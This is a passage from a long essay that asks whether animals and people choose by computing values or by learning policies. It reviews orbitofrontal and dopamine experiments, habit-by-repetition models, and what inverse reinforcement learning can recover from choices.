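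That criticism was reasonable, but it does not explain the laboratory's later results. In the 2018 experiment, testing began seven to eight weeks after the injections and continued for about eight more, and the choices showed no effect at any stage. More importantly, in a later experiment, silencing the lateral OFC disrupted choices between foods the rats had never compared before, but it had no effect on the same rats' choices between those foods a few days later.

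### New choices and familiar ones

This suggests that the brain may work out values for new choices and then, with practice, replace them with a learned policy that no longer needs the OFC, which would reconcile the results. Gardner, Sanchez and colleagues (2020), in *Processing in Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required to Estimate Subjective Preference*, ran the later experiment partly to test whether practised choices become habits, and they rejected that explanation.

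Their rats already knew pairs of foods in a fixed set of offers, such as 1 pellet of food A against 2 or 3 of food B. The researchers then added new amounts, such as 2 against 4 or 3 against 4. A rat that had memorised a response to each display (one triangle on the left and four crescents on the right means press right) would have no learned response to these. But the rats handled the new offers as well as familiar ones of a similar ratio, even in the first four trials with each. Silencing the lateral OFC made no difference. Silencing the medial OFC may have had a small effect, but it was not statistically significant.

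The researchers then offered new pairs. A rat might know foods A and C well from other pairs without ever having chosen between them. Its preference between the two shifted during roughly the first 44 trials before settling near its level on the following day, whereas a rat with a stored value for each food should have settled on an exchange rate immediately. When the researchers silenced the lateral OFC, choices were noisier and further from their later pattern, and the rats hadn't fully caught up by the end of the 176-trial session. After two more days of experience with the pair, silencing it no longer had any effect.

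Gardner and colleagues conclude that the rats consult a "goods space", a model of the available foods and how they compare. In their account, the lateral OFC helps add a new comparison to the goods space, but other regions can use that comparison once it is established.

The experiments rule out a separate response for each display, and they are evidence against a stored value for each food. A policy made up of rules for pairs of foods, stored outside the OFC, would still fit both results. For example, a rat might learn to take A unless there are more than twice as many pellets of B. It could apply that rule to 2 pellets of A against 4 of B, or 3 against 4, without further training, but it would need new experience to choose between A and C.

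The results with new pairs also fit poorly with the view that the brain puts all goods on one scale, since rats with such a scale should have needed no practice with a new pair. The error was small and temporary, and the rats may have had a rough common scale that they refined by choosing. But if they had menu-invariant values like those Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported in monkeys, they would have made no error beyond ordinary noise. Those monkeys had chosen between the same juices many times, so the recordings don't show what happens in a first comparison.

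Practice with a pair also fails to explain why the other laboratories found an effect:

| Animals | Part of OFC silenced | Experience with the goods | Effect on choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice (Kuwabara and colleagues) | lateral orbital | one pair, at least 5 days of the full task | noisier, with an erratic exchange rate |
| Rats (Gore and colleagues) | ventrolateral | one pair, trained to a set standard | noisier, with flavour preferences disrupted |
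| Rats (Gardner and colleagues, 2018) | medial | several pairs, each practised in a warm-up session | none |
| Rats (Gardner and colleagues, 2020) | lateral | a pair on its first day | less stable and noisier |
| Rats (Gardner and colleagues, 2020) | lateral | the same pair after two more days | none |

If two more days are enough to make the lateral OFC unnecessary, it should have been unnecessary for the mice and for Gore and colleagues' rats, which knew their one pair well. Gardner and colleagues suggest that variety explains the difference. Their rats had compared many foods and may have built up a framework that makes each new pair easier to learn, whereas the mice knew only one pair. Differences in exactly which area was silenced, and how completely, could also matter. Training some rats on one pair and others on many, then silencing the same area in both groups, would separate these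 explanations.

*Real-Time Value Integration during Economic Choice Is Regulated by Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2019) provides stronger evidence that established and updated preferences depend on the OFC differently. Well-trained rats ate freely from one of the familiar foods before choosing, which changed what that food was worth to them. Their preferences changed at once, without the new choices and rewards that a simple policy learner would have needed. When the OFC was silenced, established preferences still guided the rats' choices, but the change in choice no longer depended on which food they had eaten.

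This fits the idea that the OFC works out what a food is worth now and that other regions can keep using what the rat already knows. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes recordings that agree with this, in which OFC neurons respond less to an odour once the animal has drunk its fill of the juice paired with it. The choices of normal rats fit less well. After eating the food they liked less, they chose it less often, as expected, but after eating their preferred food, they chose it more often. If satiety had simply lowered the value of the food they ate, they would have chosen it less often in both cases.

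### A map of the task

Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, argue that the OFC represents the structure of a task, and that computing value is not its main job. This structure includes which situation the animal is in, what usually comes next and what outcome to expect. The brain can derive value from it, among other things. For example, an animal that knows that a symbol leads to banana pellets, and that it has just eaten a lot of them, can work out what the symbol is worth now.

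In one imaging experiment, people saw a face and a house in the same picture and had to judge whether one of them was young or old. When the age changed from one trial to the next, they had to switch to judging the other category. The right judgement therefore depended on the previous trial as well as on the picture. These rules created 16 situations that people could not have identified from the picture alone, but activity patterns in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) distinguished them. In rats, OFC neurons distinguished two sequences of odours even at points where the current odour and the expected reward were identical.

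These recordings can't rule out that the OFC holds a map only so that the brain can compute value from it. The authors therefore put more weight on an experiment by Evan Hart and colleagues. Rats first learned, without any reward, that one neutral cue, such as a tone, came before another, such as a click. Later, the click was paired with food. A normal rat then expects food after the tone too, although the tone and food were never paired. When the researchers silenced the OFC while the rats were learning that the tone preceded the click, the rats could not make this inference later. There was no value to compute at that stage, so the OFC must have been helping them learn how the cues were related.

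The task-structure account explains why rats need the OFC to compare two foods for the first time or to adjust when a food's value changes, but can often make familiar choices without it. It also fits experiments in which researchers repeatedly switch which of two cues brings a reward. Rats with a damaged or silenced OFC struggle with the first few switches but later handle even new ones normally.

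The map account explains the rat results of Gore and colleagues less easily. These rats chose between one familiar pair of options under rules that never changed, and their preferences were stable over months, yet they needed the OFC on ordinary trials. A map that contains values could accommodate both this result and the stimulation results in monkeys. But if the map contains everything relevant to an outcome, including its value, almost any effect on choice is compatible with it. The value account predicted in advance that a current would bias choices toward the juice with the larger range of values, which doesn't follow from the idea of a map.

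The interventions so far show that the OFC does more than compute value. They also make it likely that the OFC carries something close to value in at least some choices, but they don't support the claim that every choice between goods depends on values computed there.

### People with frontal damage

In *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, Camille and colleagues (2011) tested whether any value function still fits the choices of people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, which includes the medial OFC. They used a condition from economics called the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Someone violates it by choosing bundle X when she could have had Y, and on another occasion choosing Y when she could have had X and something more. No fixed value function in which more is better fits both choices. People with this damage violated the axiom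 more often than others, and the researchers concluded that the region plays a critical part in choosing by value.

Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences during decision making*, pointed out that noise could produce the same kind of result. Suppose a woman likes A more than B and B more than C, but picks the better option in each pair only 80 per cent of the time. If she chooses once from each of the three pairs, her choices will form a circle 16 per cent of the time. If her order of preference stays the same but she picks the better option 95 per cent of the time, her choices will form a circle only about 5 per cent of the time.

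Yu and colleagues had people choose repeatedly between artworks, brands of chocolate bar and gambles, to separate noise from truly circular preferences. People with ventromedial damage reversed their choices more often than healthy people or people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe, but every one of them made choices consistent with transitive preferences plus noise. Both studies found that the damage makes choices less consistent. They differ on whether patients have stopped choosing by value or still do so, but less reliably. The repeated choices make the second interpretation more convincing.

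These patients' choices were noisier, but their order of preference was intact. Ballesta and colleagues saw a similar pattern in monkeys under very weak stimulation, though the patients' damage lies nearer the midline than the region stimulated in the monkeys. The patients' choices still fit an as-if value function, but a brain could produce these choices either by computing values less precisely or by following a policy less reliably.

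## Whether people and animals learn values or policies

It is hard to tell whether someone who has finished learning is using values or a policy, because good values and a good policy lead to the same choices. The two lead to different choices during learning and when circumstances change afterwards.

### What each kind of learner should do

Suppose a rat has learned to press lever A rather than lever B for food. It may have stored an action value for each lever, or only a tendency to press each one. It might also plan, remembering what each lever leads to and working out, when it chooses, how much it wants that outcome. Researchers call this model-based choice.

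| Event | Stored action values | Stored policy | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays more than usual | A's value rises, B's stays the same | tendency for A rises, tendency for B falls | the rat expects more food from A |
| A appears beside a new lever, C | the rat compares the two stored values | the rat has only a tendency it formed when choosing between A and B | the rat compares what A and C lead to |
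| The rat stops wanting the food | it keeps pressing at first | it keeps pressing at first | it stops at once |

An animal that keeps working for food it no longer wants is not planning, but it could be using either stored values or a learned policy.

It is also hard to tell from choices alone whether the tendency for B has fallen. Under softmax choice, the rat becomes less likely to press B when A's value rises, even if B's value has not changed.

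### Rewards that people missed

In Li and Daw's experiment (*Signals in Human Striatum Are Appropriate for Policy Update*, 2011), people chose between two options while in a brain scanner. They then saw how much money they had won and how much the other option would have paid.

A learner of action values can use the rewards from both options to correct both values, each with its own prediction error. Suppose A has a value of 0.8 and B a value of 0.4, the learning rate is 0.1, and both options give a reward of 1. A's value rises by 0.02 and B's by 0.06, so the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.36. A policy learner that responds only to the difference between the two rewards would not change, because the rewards are equal.

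Li and Daw found that activity in the striatum rose with the reward people received and fell with the reward they had missed, but did not vary with the reward they expected. An error signal for learning an action's value has to subtract the expected reward, so Li and Daw concluded that the striatum was training a preference between the options rather than a separate value for each.

Their conclusion depends partly on not finding an effect of expectation, which a scanner can easily miss. *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* found one. Striatal activity rose with the difference between the chosen and unchosen outcomes and fell with the difference that people expected. We would expect this if people learned how much better one option is than the other.

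However, a policy learner with a baseline also subtracts an expectation. When someone nearly always takes the better option, the baseline nearly equals that option's value. The effect of expectation therefore counts against a policy learner without a baseline, but it does not show that people store action values.

### Symbols in new pairs

A more direct test is to move an option to a new pair. Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*, taught 28 people to choose between abstract symbols that always appeared in the same pairs. In some pairs, each choice won either half a euro or nothing. The better symbol won 75 per cent of the time and the worse one 25 per cent. In other pairs, each choice lost either half a euro or nothing, and the better symbol lost 25 per cent of the time. For half of the pairs, people saw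 only the outcome of their choice, and for the rest they saw the outcomes of both symbols.

People saw each pair 24 times in a session. After the fourth session they took a surprise test on the eight symbols from that session, in every possible pairing. They had to pick the symbol with the higher value, with no feedback and no money at stake.

| Symbol | Average outcome | Test choices, if people had seen one outcome | Test choices, if people had seen both |
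|---|---|---|---|
| Wins 75% of the time | +37.5 cents | 78% | 83% |
| Wins 25% of the time | +12.5 cents | 51% | 40% |
| Loses 25% of the time | −12.5 cents | 45% | 61% |
| Loses 75% of the time | −37.5 cents | 25% | 17% |

When people had seen both outcomes during learning, in the test they chose a symbol that lost money on average more often than one that won money on average. A standard model that learns action values, fitted to the same people, predicted the opposite, with the winning symbol chosen in 66 per cent of all its test pairings and the losing one in 37 per cent.

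A policy could explain this reversal, because the losing symbol had been the right choice in its pair and the winning symbol had been the wrong one. But a policy alone does not explain how often people chose the better symbol from each pair in the test. During learning, they chose the better symbol about equally often whether the pair involved gains or losses (83 and 86 per cent when they saw both outcomes). If only those learned tendencies had guided choices in the test, people should have chosen the two better symbols about equally often, yet they chose one 83 per cent of the time and the other 61 per cent.

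The policy-gradient rule fails here because, with two options, each update raises one tendency by as much as it lowers the other. The tendencies therefore reflect the difference between the two symbols, but not whether the pair as a whole is good or bad.

Palminteri and colleagues proposed that people learn values relative to the situation. In their model, the learner also estimates the average outcome of each pair and subtracts it from every reward before updating the symbol's value. By the end of learning, the model's estimated averages for the gain and loss pairs with full feedback were about 34 cents apart. If we set them to +17 and −17 cents, the four symbols in the table have relative values of 20.5, −4.5, 4.5 and −20.5 cents. Ranking the symbols by these values gives the same order as people's choices in the test.

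The true averages are +25 and −25 cents. If people had practised long enough to learn these, both better symbols would have a relative value of 12.5 cents, and the model would make the same prediction as a policy. The experiment can distinguish the two explanations partly because it stopped while people were still learning.

Subtracting the average also explains how people learn to avoid losses. Someone who avoids a loss receives nothing, so a learner that uses only the raw outcome has little to reinforce. When the average outcome is −17 cents, receiving nothing counts as a gain of 17 cents. People learned equally well from gains and losses. The model reproduced this result, whereas the standard model predicted worse learning from losses. A policy learner with a baseline would get the same benefit.

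The relative-value model also explained activity in the striatum and parts of the frontal cortex better than the absolute-value model did, even though the researchers had chosen those areas because their activity followed the absolute model.

These results are evidence that people don't learn only a policy, but weaker evidence that they use values by default. The instructions were to choose the symbol with the higher value, and Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can compute values when a task requires it. People might also have combined a learned tendency to choose a symbol with a memory of whether it came from a winning or losing pair.

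The results also seem to conflict with the menu invariance that Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found in monkeys. The monkeys saw each juice in several pairs, so it was useful to know what a juice was worth regardless of the alternative. Each symbol in this experiment kept the same partner until the test, so people had no reason to learn more than how it compared with that partner.

### When food loses its worth

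Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal takes the current worth of a reward into account. Researchers first train a rat to press a lever for food pellets. They then let it eat its fill of the pellets, or make it ill after it eats them, so that it no longer wants them. Finally, they return the lever but deliver no pellets, because tasting an unwanted pellet would let the rat learn a new response.

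If the rat presses less from the start, it must be connecting the lever with the pellets and the pellets with their present worth. A stored policy or action value would not change so quickly. An action value of 3 for the lever stays at 3 until the rat presses it and experiences a worse outcome. The name "value" is misleading here, because the number reflects how rewarding pressing used to be, and the rat may no longer want the pellets.

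After long training, animals often keep pressing a lever for a reward that has been devalued. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes this insensitivity as the basic feature that classic theories of habit share with "model-free" learning, in which the animal relies on stored results without planning. Devaluation experiments therefore show that trained behaviour can stop depending on the reward's current value, but not whether the animal has stored a value or a tendency to act.

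People seem to combine planning with stored results. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011), a first choice usually led to one set of further options and occasionally to another. Suppose choice A usually leads to the red options but this time leads to the blue ones, and the person wins there. A learner that only strengthens successful actions will repeat A, while a planner who knows that choice B usually leads to the blue options will switch to B.

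People's choices showed both influences. Activity in the ventral striatum also reflected both, in proportions that matched their choices. This surprised Daw and colleagues, who had expected the striatal signal to reflect only stored results. The result suggests that even a signal often treated as a simple record of past rewards can include values that the brain works out from the structure of a task. The influence that made people repeat A could still have come from either action values or a policy.

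### Habits that grow by repetition

Most models of habit had assumed that habits are stored as action values. In *Habits without Values*, Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) modeled the older idea that an animal becomes more likely to do something simply because it has done it before, regardless of reward. According to *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, Edward Thorndike proposed this idea more than a century ago as the law of exercise. He also proposed the more famous law of effect, which holds that animals repeat actions that lead to reward.

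*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* uses the same learning rule as Miller and colleagues. In its simplest form, it is

H ← H + α(A − H)

where H is the strength of the habit, α is the learning rate, and A is 1 for the action just taken and 0 for the others. Reward does not appear in the rule. If α is 0.1 and H starts at 0, ten presses in a row raise the habit for that lever to 0.65, and thirty raise it to 0.96.

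The rat needs some other reason to begin pressing, such as wanting the food. Once it has pressed often enough, the habit can keep it pressing after the food has lost its value. The habit weakens only when the rat does something else. The model also explains why a well-trained animal keeps pressing even when the food starts arriving whether or not it presses.

Habits of this kind would also make animals repeat recent choices between options they value about equally, as Padoa-Schioppa's monkeys did. Researchers whose models leave out this tendency to repeat might mistake its effects for imprecise values.

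Reward and repetition are hard to separate in ordinary life because people repeat what works. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often people performed a response independently of its value. The study was a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data. More frequent choices during training led to stronger habits in the test, and these habits had little relation to value-based measures of habit.

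A learner of action values can also appear to favour frequent actions. Suppose two actions each give a reward of 1, their values start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. An action's value is then 0.41 after 5 attempts and 0.88 after 20, so the learner will prefer the more familiar action. To avoid this, experiments on repetition need enough training for both values to settle, or a task in which the responses earn no reward. The weak relation between frequency and the value-based measures makes this explanation less likely for the results of Nebe and colleagues but does not rule it out.

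*Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* also found that habits grew through repetition alone, based on models fitted to people's responses. People made fewer errors and responded faster when a practised sequence matched their current goal. A habit can therefore help someone get an outcome they want, so its usefulness is not evidence that the person consulted a value.

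### A dopamine signal for actions

If the brain strengthens actions by repetition, it needs a signal that reflects which action the animal has just taken and how unexpected that action was. The best candidate is a dopamine signal that Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues recorded in mice and reported in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025). A mouse started each trial by poking its nose into a central port, which triggered a rapid series of tones. It then had to go left or right for water, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or high.

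Silencing the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, impaired trained mice's choices in this task, while silencing the dorsomedial striatum did not. When the researchers destroyed this region before training, mice learned more slowly and never performed as well as normal mice. Destroying only the dopamine neurons that project there had a similar effect, without slowing the mice's movements.

An action prediction error is the difference between the action an animal takes and the action predicted in that situation. If a mouse has a habit strength of 0.9 for going left after a high sound, then going left produces an error of 0.1. Before training, with a habit strength of 0.5, the same movement would produce an error of 0.5.

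Dopamine in the tail of the striatum followed this pattern. It rose when mice turned towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, both during the task and while they explored an open arena. The response shrank as they learned the task, and changes in speed and turning angle did not account for most of the decline. It was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the familiar movement produced a larger response again.

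The signal did not change significantly, however, when a mouse received more or less water than expected, or when the expected value of an action changed. Dopamine in the ventral striatum changed in both cases, as a reward prediction error should.

The researchers tested whether the signal drives learning by triggering dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice left the central port. They did this on trials where the sound pointed to the side opposite the stimulated half of the brain. Over the session, the mice became more likely to choose that side. They did not favour it immediately on the stimulated trials, so the dopamine was not simply pushing them in that direction. They also did not prefer places where they received the stimulation, which suggests that it was not rewarding.

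The effect also depended on where and when dopamine was released. Mice did not change their choices when release was triggered in the ventral striatum at the same moment, or in the tail when they learned the outcome. In a free-choice task, however, mice favoured a port that came with dopamine release in the ventral striatum but not one that came with release in the tail. Natural dopamine release in the tail seems to work in a similar way to triggered release there, because after a larger response mice were more likely to repeat a choice and their next path was more like the last one.

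This is the strongest evidence so far that animals have a teaching signal for actions that does not depend on value. Dopamine in the tail may also have other functions. The researchers saw it respond to threats in the same mice, and other laboratories have linked dopamine there to learning about danger. Different dopamine neurons might carry the two signals.

A mouse cannot learn the task from action prediction errors alone, because they reinforce whatever it already does. Suppose a mouse goes left after a high sound half the time, and its habit strength for going left is 0.5. Half of its choices raise the strength and half lower it by the same amount, so the average change is zero. If chance did produce a preference, it would be as likely to favour the wrong side as the correct one.

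Now suppose that learning from reward raises correct choices to 65 per cent. The habit for the correct choice grows from 0.5 towards 0.65, which makes correct choices more frequent and strengthens the habit further. In Greenstreet and colleagues' simulations, a learner with only action prediction errors never learned the task. A learner with an actor and critic trained by reward did learn it, and a learner with both systems learned fastest.

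The results in mice fitted this account. Silencing either type of output neuron in the tail had little effect on choices early in training, but the effect grew once mice were getting more than about 65 per cent right. In the simulations, the habit system took over if the actor's associations faded as rewards became predictable. The critic kept its estimates of value, so a trained animal could have neurons that track expected reward while another system makes the choice.

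Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that habits in the tail of the striatum can be seen as storing the long-term value of an action, because the mice first took those actions in pursuit of reward. Sripada similarly argues that value shapes a policy learner during training. But a habit strength of 0.9 measures how consistently a mouse went left, and it would be the same if the reward had been twice as large and the mouse equally consistent.

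### Dopamine as a learning rate

In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023), Luke Coddington, Sarah Lindo and Joshua Dudman asked what dopamine does when an animal learns from reward. Thirsty mice heard a half-second tone and received sweetened water one second after it ended, whatever they did in the meantime. Over hundreds of trials, the mice learned to prepare by licking early and to react faster when the water came.

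The researchers modelled this as learning a policy for collecting water quickly. In their model, an error signal based on how quickly the mouse collected the water determined the direction of each change to the policy, while dopamine determined only the size. In the usual account of reward prediction errors, dopamine determines both.

Differences between individual mice fitted the new model better. Mice with larger dopamine responses to water in the first 100 trials later prepared less and took longer to collect it. If dopamine directly reinforced successful behaviour, we might expect the opposite. In the model, mice with large early dopamine responses already reacted strongly to the arrival of water, so they learned to prepare for it more slowly.

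Such a correlation is weak evidence with only nine mice, so the researchers also changed the dopamine signal. In one group of mice, they roughly doubled the natural dopamine response to water only on trials when the mouse had started licking early, and in another group only when it had not. If extra dopamine means the outcome was better than expected, the first group should have learned to lick early more often.

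The model predicted the reverse. When a mouse licked early, it tended to collect the water more slowly than the model predicted, so the error was usually negative. A higher learning rate on those trials would make the mouse learn more from these negative errors and lick less. When it had not licked early, the result was more often better than expected, so a higher learning rate would increase licking. As predicted, the five mice that received stimulation after early licking ended up licking less in advance than the six that received it on the other trials.

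Longer and more powerful pulses after early licking reversed the result. Mice learned to lick more, as if the dopamine had signalled a better outcome. The researchers note that stimulation this strong is common in the field. Some experiments that seemed to show that animals learn about value from dopamine may therefore have produced an effect that natural dopamine responses do not.

The finding applies to a narrow situation. The water was free, and the mice did not have to choose between goods, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they would value two drinks on one scale. The model still has to score each attempt, as other policy-gradient learners do.

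Policy learning may also explain how people improve at a physical skill. Someone throwing a ball at a skittle can release it at any angle and many speeds, so learning a separate value for each possible throw is impractical. A policy learner can instead store an average throw and how much its throws vary. It moves the average towards throws that land closer than usual and away from those that land further off, and it reduces the variation as it improves. People's throwing improves in much the same way.

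### Action values and other signals of value

Some evidence also favours action values. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning* reports a brain-imaging study of 39 people. Activity in the striatum and midbrain followed errors in predicting the value of a situation, as actor-critic learning predicts, but the researchers also found signals related to updating the values of individual actions. They concluded that the two kinds of learning work together.

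*Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* found that dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, just in front of the tail of the striatum, most closely resembled errors in predicting action values. Greenstreet and colleagues also recorded responses to reward in the dorsolateral striatum. Neighbouring parts of the striatum may therefore receive quite different teaching signals, and one could learn a policy while another learns action values.

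These results are hard to interpret because the candidate errors are similar. If an animal nearly always chooses the action worth 3, the value of the situation is also close to 3, so the same reward produces nearly the same error under either account. Distinguishing the two accounts requires trials in which the animal takes an action much better or worse than its usual choice, and well-trained animals rarely do this.

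Dopamine prediction errors are not necessarily about reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in 14 rats that heard one neutral cue followed by another, with no food. Both cues produced a dopamine response at first. The response to the second cue then fell faster than the response to the first, as expected if the rats had learned that the first cue predicted the second. In a separate group of rats, reversing the order restored the response to the cue that now came first and was no longer predicted.

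As in Evan Hart's experiment, the researchers then paired the second cue with food, so normal rats came to expect food after the first cue too. Costa and colleagues silenced the lateral OFC only during the final test, which disrupted this inference and the dopamine signals in the ventral striatum that depended on it. Dopamine therefore seems to signal prediction errors about neutral events as well as about reward, including reward the animal has only inferred. If so, the action prediction errors in the tail of the striatum may be another example of a general teaching signal.

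Li and Daw's striatal signal and the mice that learned to collect water give some reason to doubt that the brain always learns by storing action values. But neither is evidence that it learns without evaluating outcomes, since the signal depended on how much money people won and missed, and the mice learned from how well each attempt had gone. Only learning by repetition requires no evaluation, and it cannot find the rewarded action by itself.

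But these experiments do not show that the evaluations share a common currency. The mice worked for water, the rats for food and the people for money, so a separate scale for each kind of reward could explain the results. To test for a shared scale, experimenters would have to train one policy with two unlike rewards, such as juice and warmth, and check whether the rate at which the animal trades one for the other also predicts how much it learns from each.

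## What inverse reinforcement learning can recover when no value was computed

Researchers cannot record from or silence the brains of most choosers, so they often have only the choices as evidence. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from those choices. Ng and Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They meant it to help machines learn skills from demonstrations and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

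In the standard version of inverse reinforcement learning, the observer knows the chooser's possible states and actions, where those actions lead and how much the chooser discounts the future. The observer has also watched long enough to know the chooser's policy, and looks for a reward function R that makes this policy optimal. The problem is defined without reference to the chooser's internal processes, so it is the same whether the policy came from comparing stored values or from directly training tendencies to act.

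The observer needs a choice model. Ng and Russell assumed that the chooser always takes a best action, which leaves an enormous number of candidate rewards. These include a constant reward, under which every policy is optimal (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012, *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). To pick one candidate, Ng and Russell looked for a reward under which the observed policy beats its rivals by a wide margin (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

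Real choosers are less consistent than this. A taxi driver may take different routes between the same two places, some slower than others. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed maximum-entropy IRL for such cases. The observer describes each route by features, such as its length, and averages them over the driver's trips. Many policies would produce the same averages. The observer picks the most random of them, the one with the highest entropy, to avoid assuming anything about the driver that the data don't support. This policy is a softmax with a weight on each feature, and the weights define the reward. When Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, it correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes held back for testing. A revised version from 2010 removed a bias towards risk that appeared when actions had uncertain outcomes.

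### The four levers, seen from outside

Suppose a monkey chooses among the four levers from earlier, which pay 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Each drop is worth 1 to it, and it chooses by softmax at a temperature of 1. The exponentials of the payoffs are 2.7, 7.4, 20.1 and 20.1, and dividing each by their total gives choice probabilities of about 0.05, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.40.

An observer who knows the temperature τ but not the payoffs can reverse the calculation. For any two levers a and b,

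R(a) − R(b) = τ log(π(a) / π(b))

The observer infers that the third lever is worth 1 more than the second, the second is worth 1 more than the first, and the third and fourth are worth the same. The observer cannot recover the level of the payoffs, because 101, 102, 103 and 103 drops would produce the same choices. If the temperature is also unknown, the observer cannot recover the unit either, because assuming a temperature of 2 would double every inferred difference. But at any temperature, the step from the first lever to the second equals the step from the second to the third, so the choices determine a cardinal scale except for its zero and unit.

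Now suppose a policy learner trained on juice alone and settled on the policy (0, 0, 1, 0). If the observer assumes that the training succeeded, they can infer from the choices only that no lever gives more juice than the third. The amounts could be 1, 2, 3 and 3, or 0, 0, 3 and 0, or 3 for every lever. Picking the rewards that maximize the margin between the third lever and the others would not help. If rewards had to lie between 0 and 1, this rule would assign 1 to the third lever and 0 to the others, which only copies the policy. It would also rate the first and fourth levers equally, although the fourth gives three times as much juice.

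The observer can also recover the payoffs from a policy learner, if the learner trains towards a slightly different goal. So whether the monkey computed values doesn't by itself explain why the observer recovered the payoffs in one case and failed in the other.

### A policy that reveals the payoffs without storing them

Suppose the monkey's training favours variety as well as juice. Entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), measures the variety. It is 0 for a monkey that always presses the same lever and 1.39 for one that presses all four equally often. The goal is to maximise

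J = Σ π(a) R(a) − τ Σ π(a) log π(a)

where τ now sets how much variety counts relative to juice.

The slope of J with respect to π(a) is R(a) − τ log π(a) − τ. The probabilities have to sum to 1, so the monkey can press one lever more often only by pressing others less. If the slope were higher for one lever than for another, moving some probability to it would raise J. At the maximum, the slopes must therefore be equal, which means that

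R(a) − τ log π(a) = C, the same number for every lever

Rearranging this and making the probabilities sum to 1 gives

π(a) = exp(R(a)/τ) / Σ exp(R(b)/τ)

This is softmax choice. With τ at 1, the monkey presses the levers with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.40, as before. C is 3.92 for each lever: 1 + 2.92 for the first, 2 + 1.92 for the second, and 3 + 0.92 for the other two. J is also 3.92, the sum of 2.75 drops of juice on average and 1.17 of entropy. J would be only 3 if the monkey always pressed the third lever, and 3.69 if it split its presses evenly between the third and fourth.

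The monkey can reach this policy with the policy-gradient rule from earlier. After each press, it uses R − τ log π(a) in place of R, which adds a larger bonus for levers it presses less often. The bonus is 1.39 for a lever it presses a quarter of the time and 0.05 for one it presses 95 per cent of the time. If the four tendencies start at 0, they settle at −1.25, −0.25, 0.75 and 0.75. Every press then counts as 3.92, which equals the baseline, so the tendencies stop changing. The monkey never estimates how much juice a particular lever gives.

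These tendencies measure how strongly the monkey favours each lever. They are spaced exactly like the payoffs, so a neuron that encoded them would correlate perfectly with the payoffs of the four levers, and a defender of value could object that they are values under another name. But they would be the same if every lever gave 10 more drops, and half as far apart if τ were 2, so no one could work out from them how much juice the monkey expects.

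An agent can also compute values that its choices don't fully reveal. A Q-learner can store the exact values 1, 2, 3 and 3, always take the highest, and break the tie by taking whichever lever comes first. An observer would learn no more from its choices than from those of the monkey that trained on juice alone.

| Chooser | What it stores | Choice probabilities | What the choices reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
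| Q-learner with softmax choice | action values | 0.05, 0.15, 0.40, 0.40 | differences in payoff |
| Policy learner, juice and variety | tendencies | 0.05, 0.15, 0.40, 0.40 | differences in payoff |
| Q-learner that takes the highest value | action values | 0, 0, 1, 0 | no lever beats the third |
| Policy learner, juice alone | tendencies | near 0, 0, 1, 0 | no lever beats the third |

Whether the observer can recover the payoffs therefore depends on how choice probabilities vary with reward. If a slightly better lever gets slightly more presses, the observer can infer from the choices how much better it is, but if the best lever gets every press, the observer can infer only that it is the best.

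Economists derived the same probabilities from a model in which the monkey has no taste for variety. It always presses the lever it likes best at that moment, but its liking for each lever fluctuates in ways the observer cannot see. If the fluctuations follow a type 1 extreme value distribution, the monkey presses the levers with softmax frequencies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) showed that the 2010 version of maximum-entropy IRL is equivalent to a standard economic method for estimating such models, provided that the reward is a weighted sum of features.

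The payoff differences are the same under both accounts, but the 1.17 of entropy means something different in each. For the monkey with fluctuating tastes, it is real enjoyment, because the lever it picks is worth on average 1.17 drops more at that moment than it usually is. For the monkey that trained for variety, it is only a bonus in the training goal. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that two methods can produce the same policy even when reward and noise mean different things in each.

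Rawat and Rust also question why people would care about the entropy of their own policy. This is a fair objection if the training goal is meant to describe human psychology, although varied choices do keep a learner exploring. But the argument about recovery depends only on the possibility of a chooser that has no stored values and whose choices still reveal the payoffs.

### When actions have later consequences

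The levers are an easy case because each press ends the trial. In a longer task, a softmax policy fixes only the advantage of each action, which is its action value minus the value of the state:

Q(s, a) − V(s) = τ log π(a|s)

In this formula, Q and V also include the entropy of later choices. An action can have a high advantage because it is rewarding in itself or because it leads to high-value states, and the policy alone does not show which.

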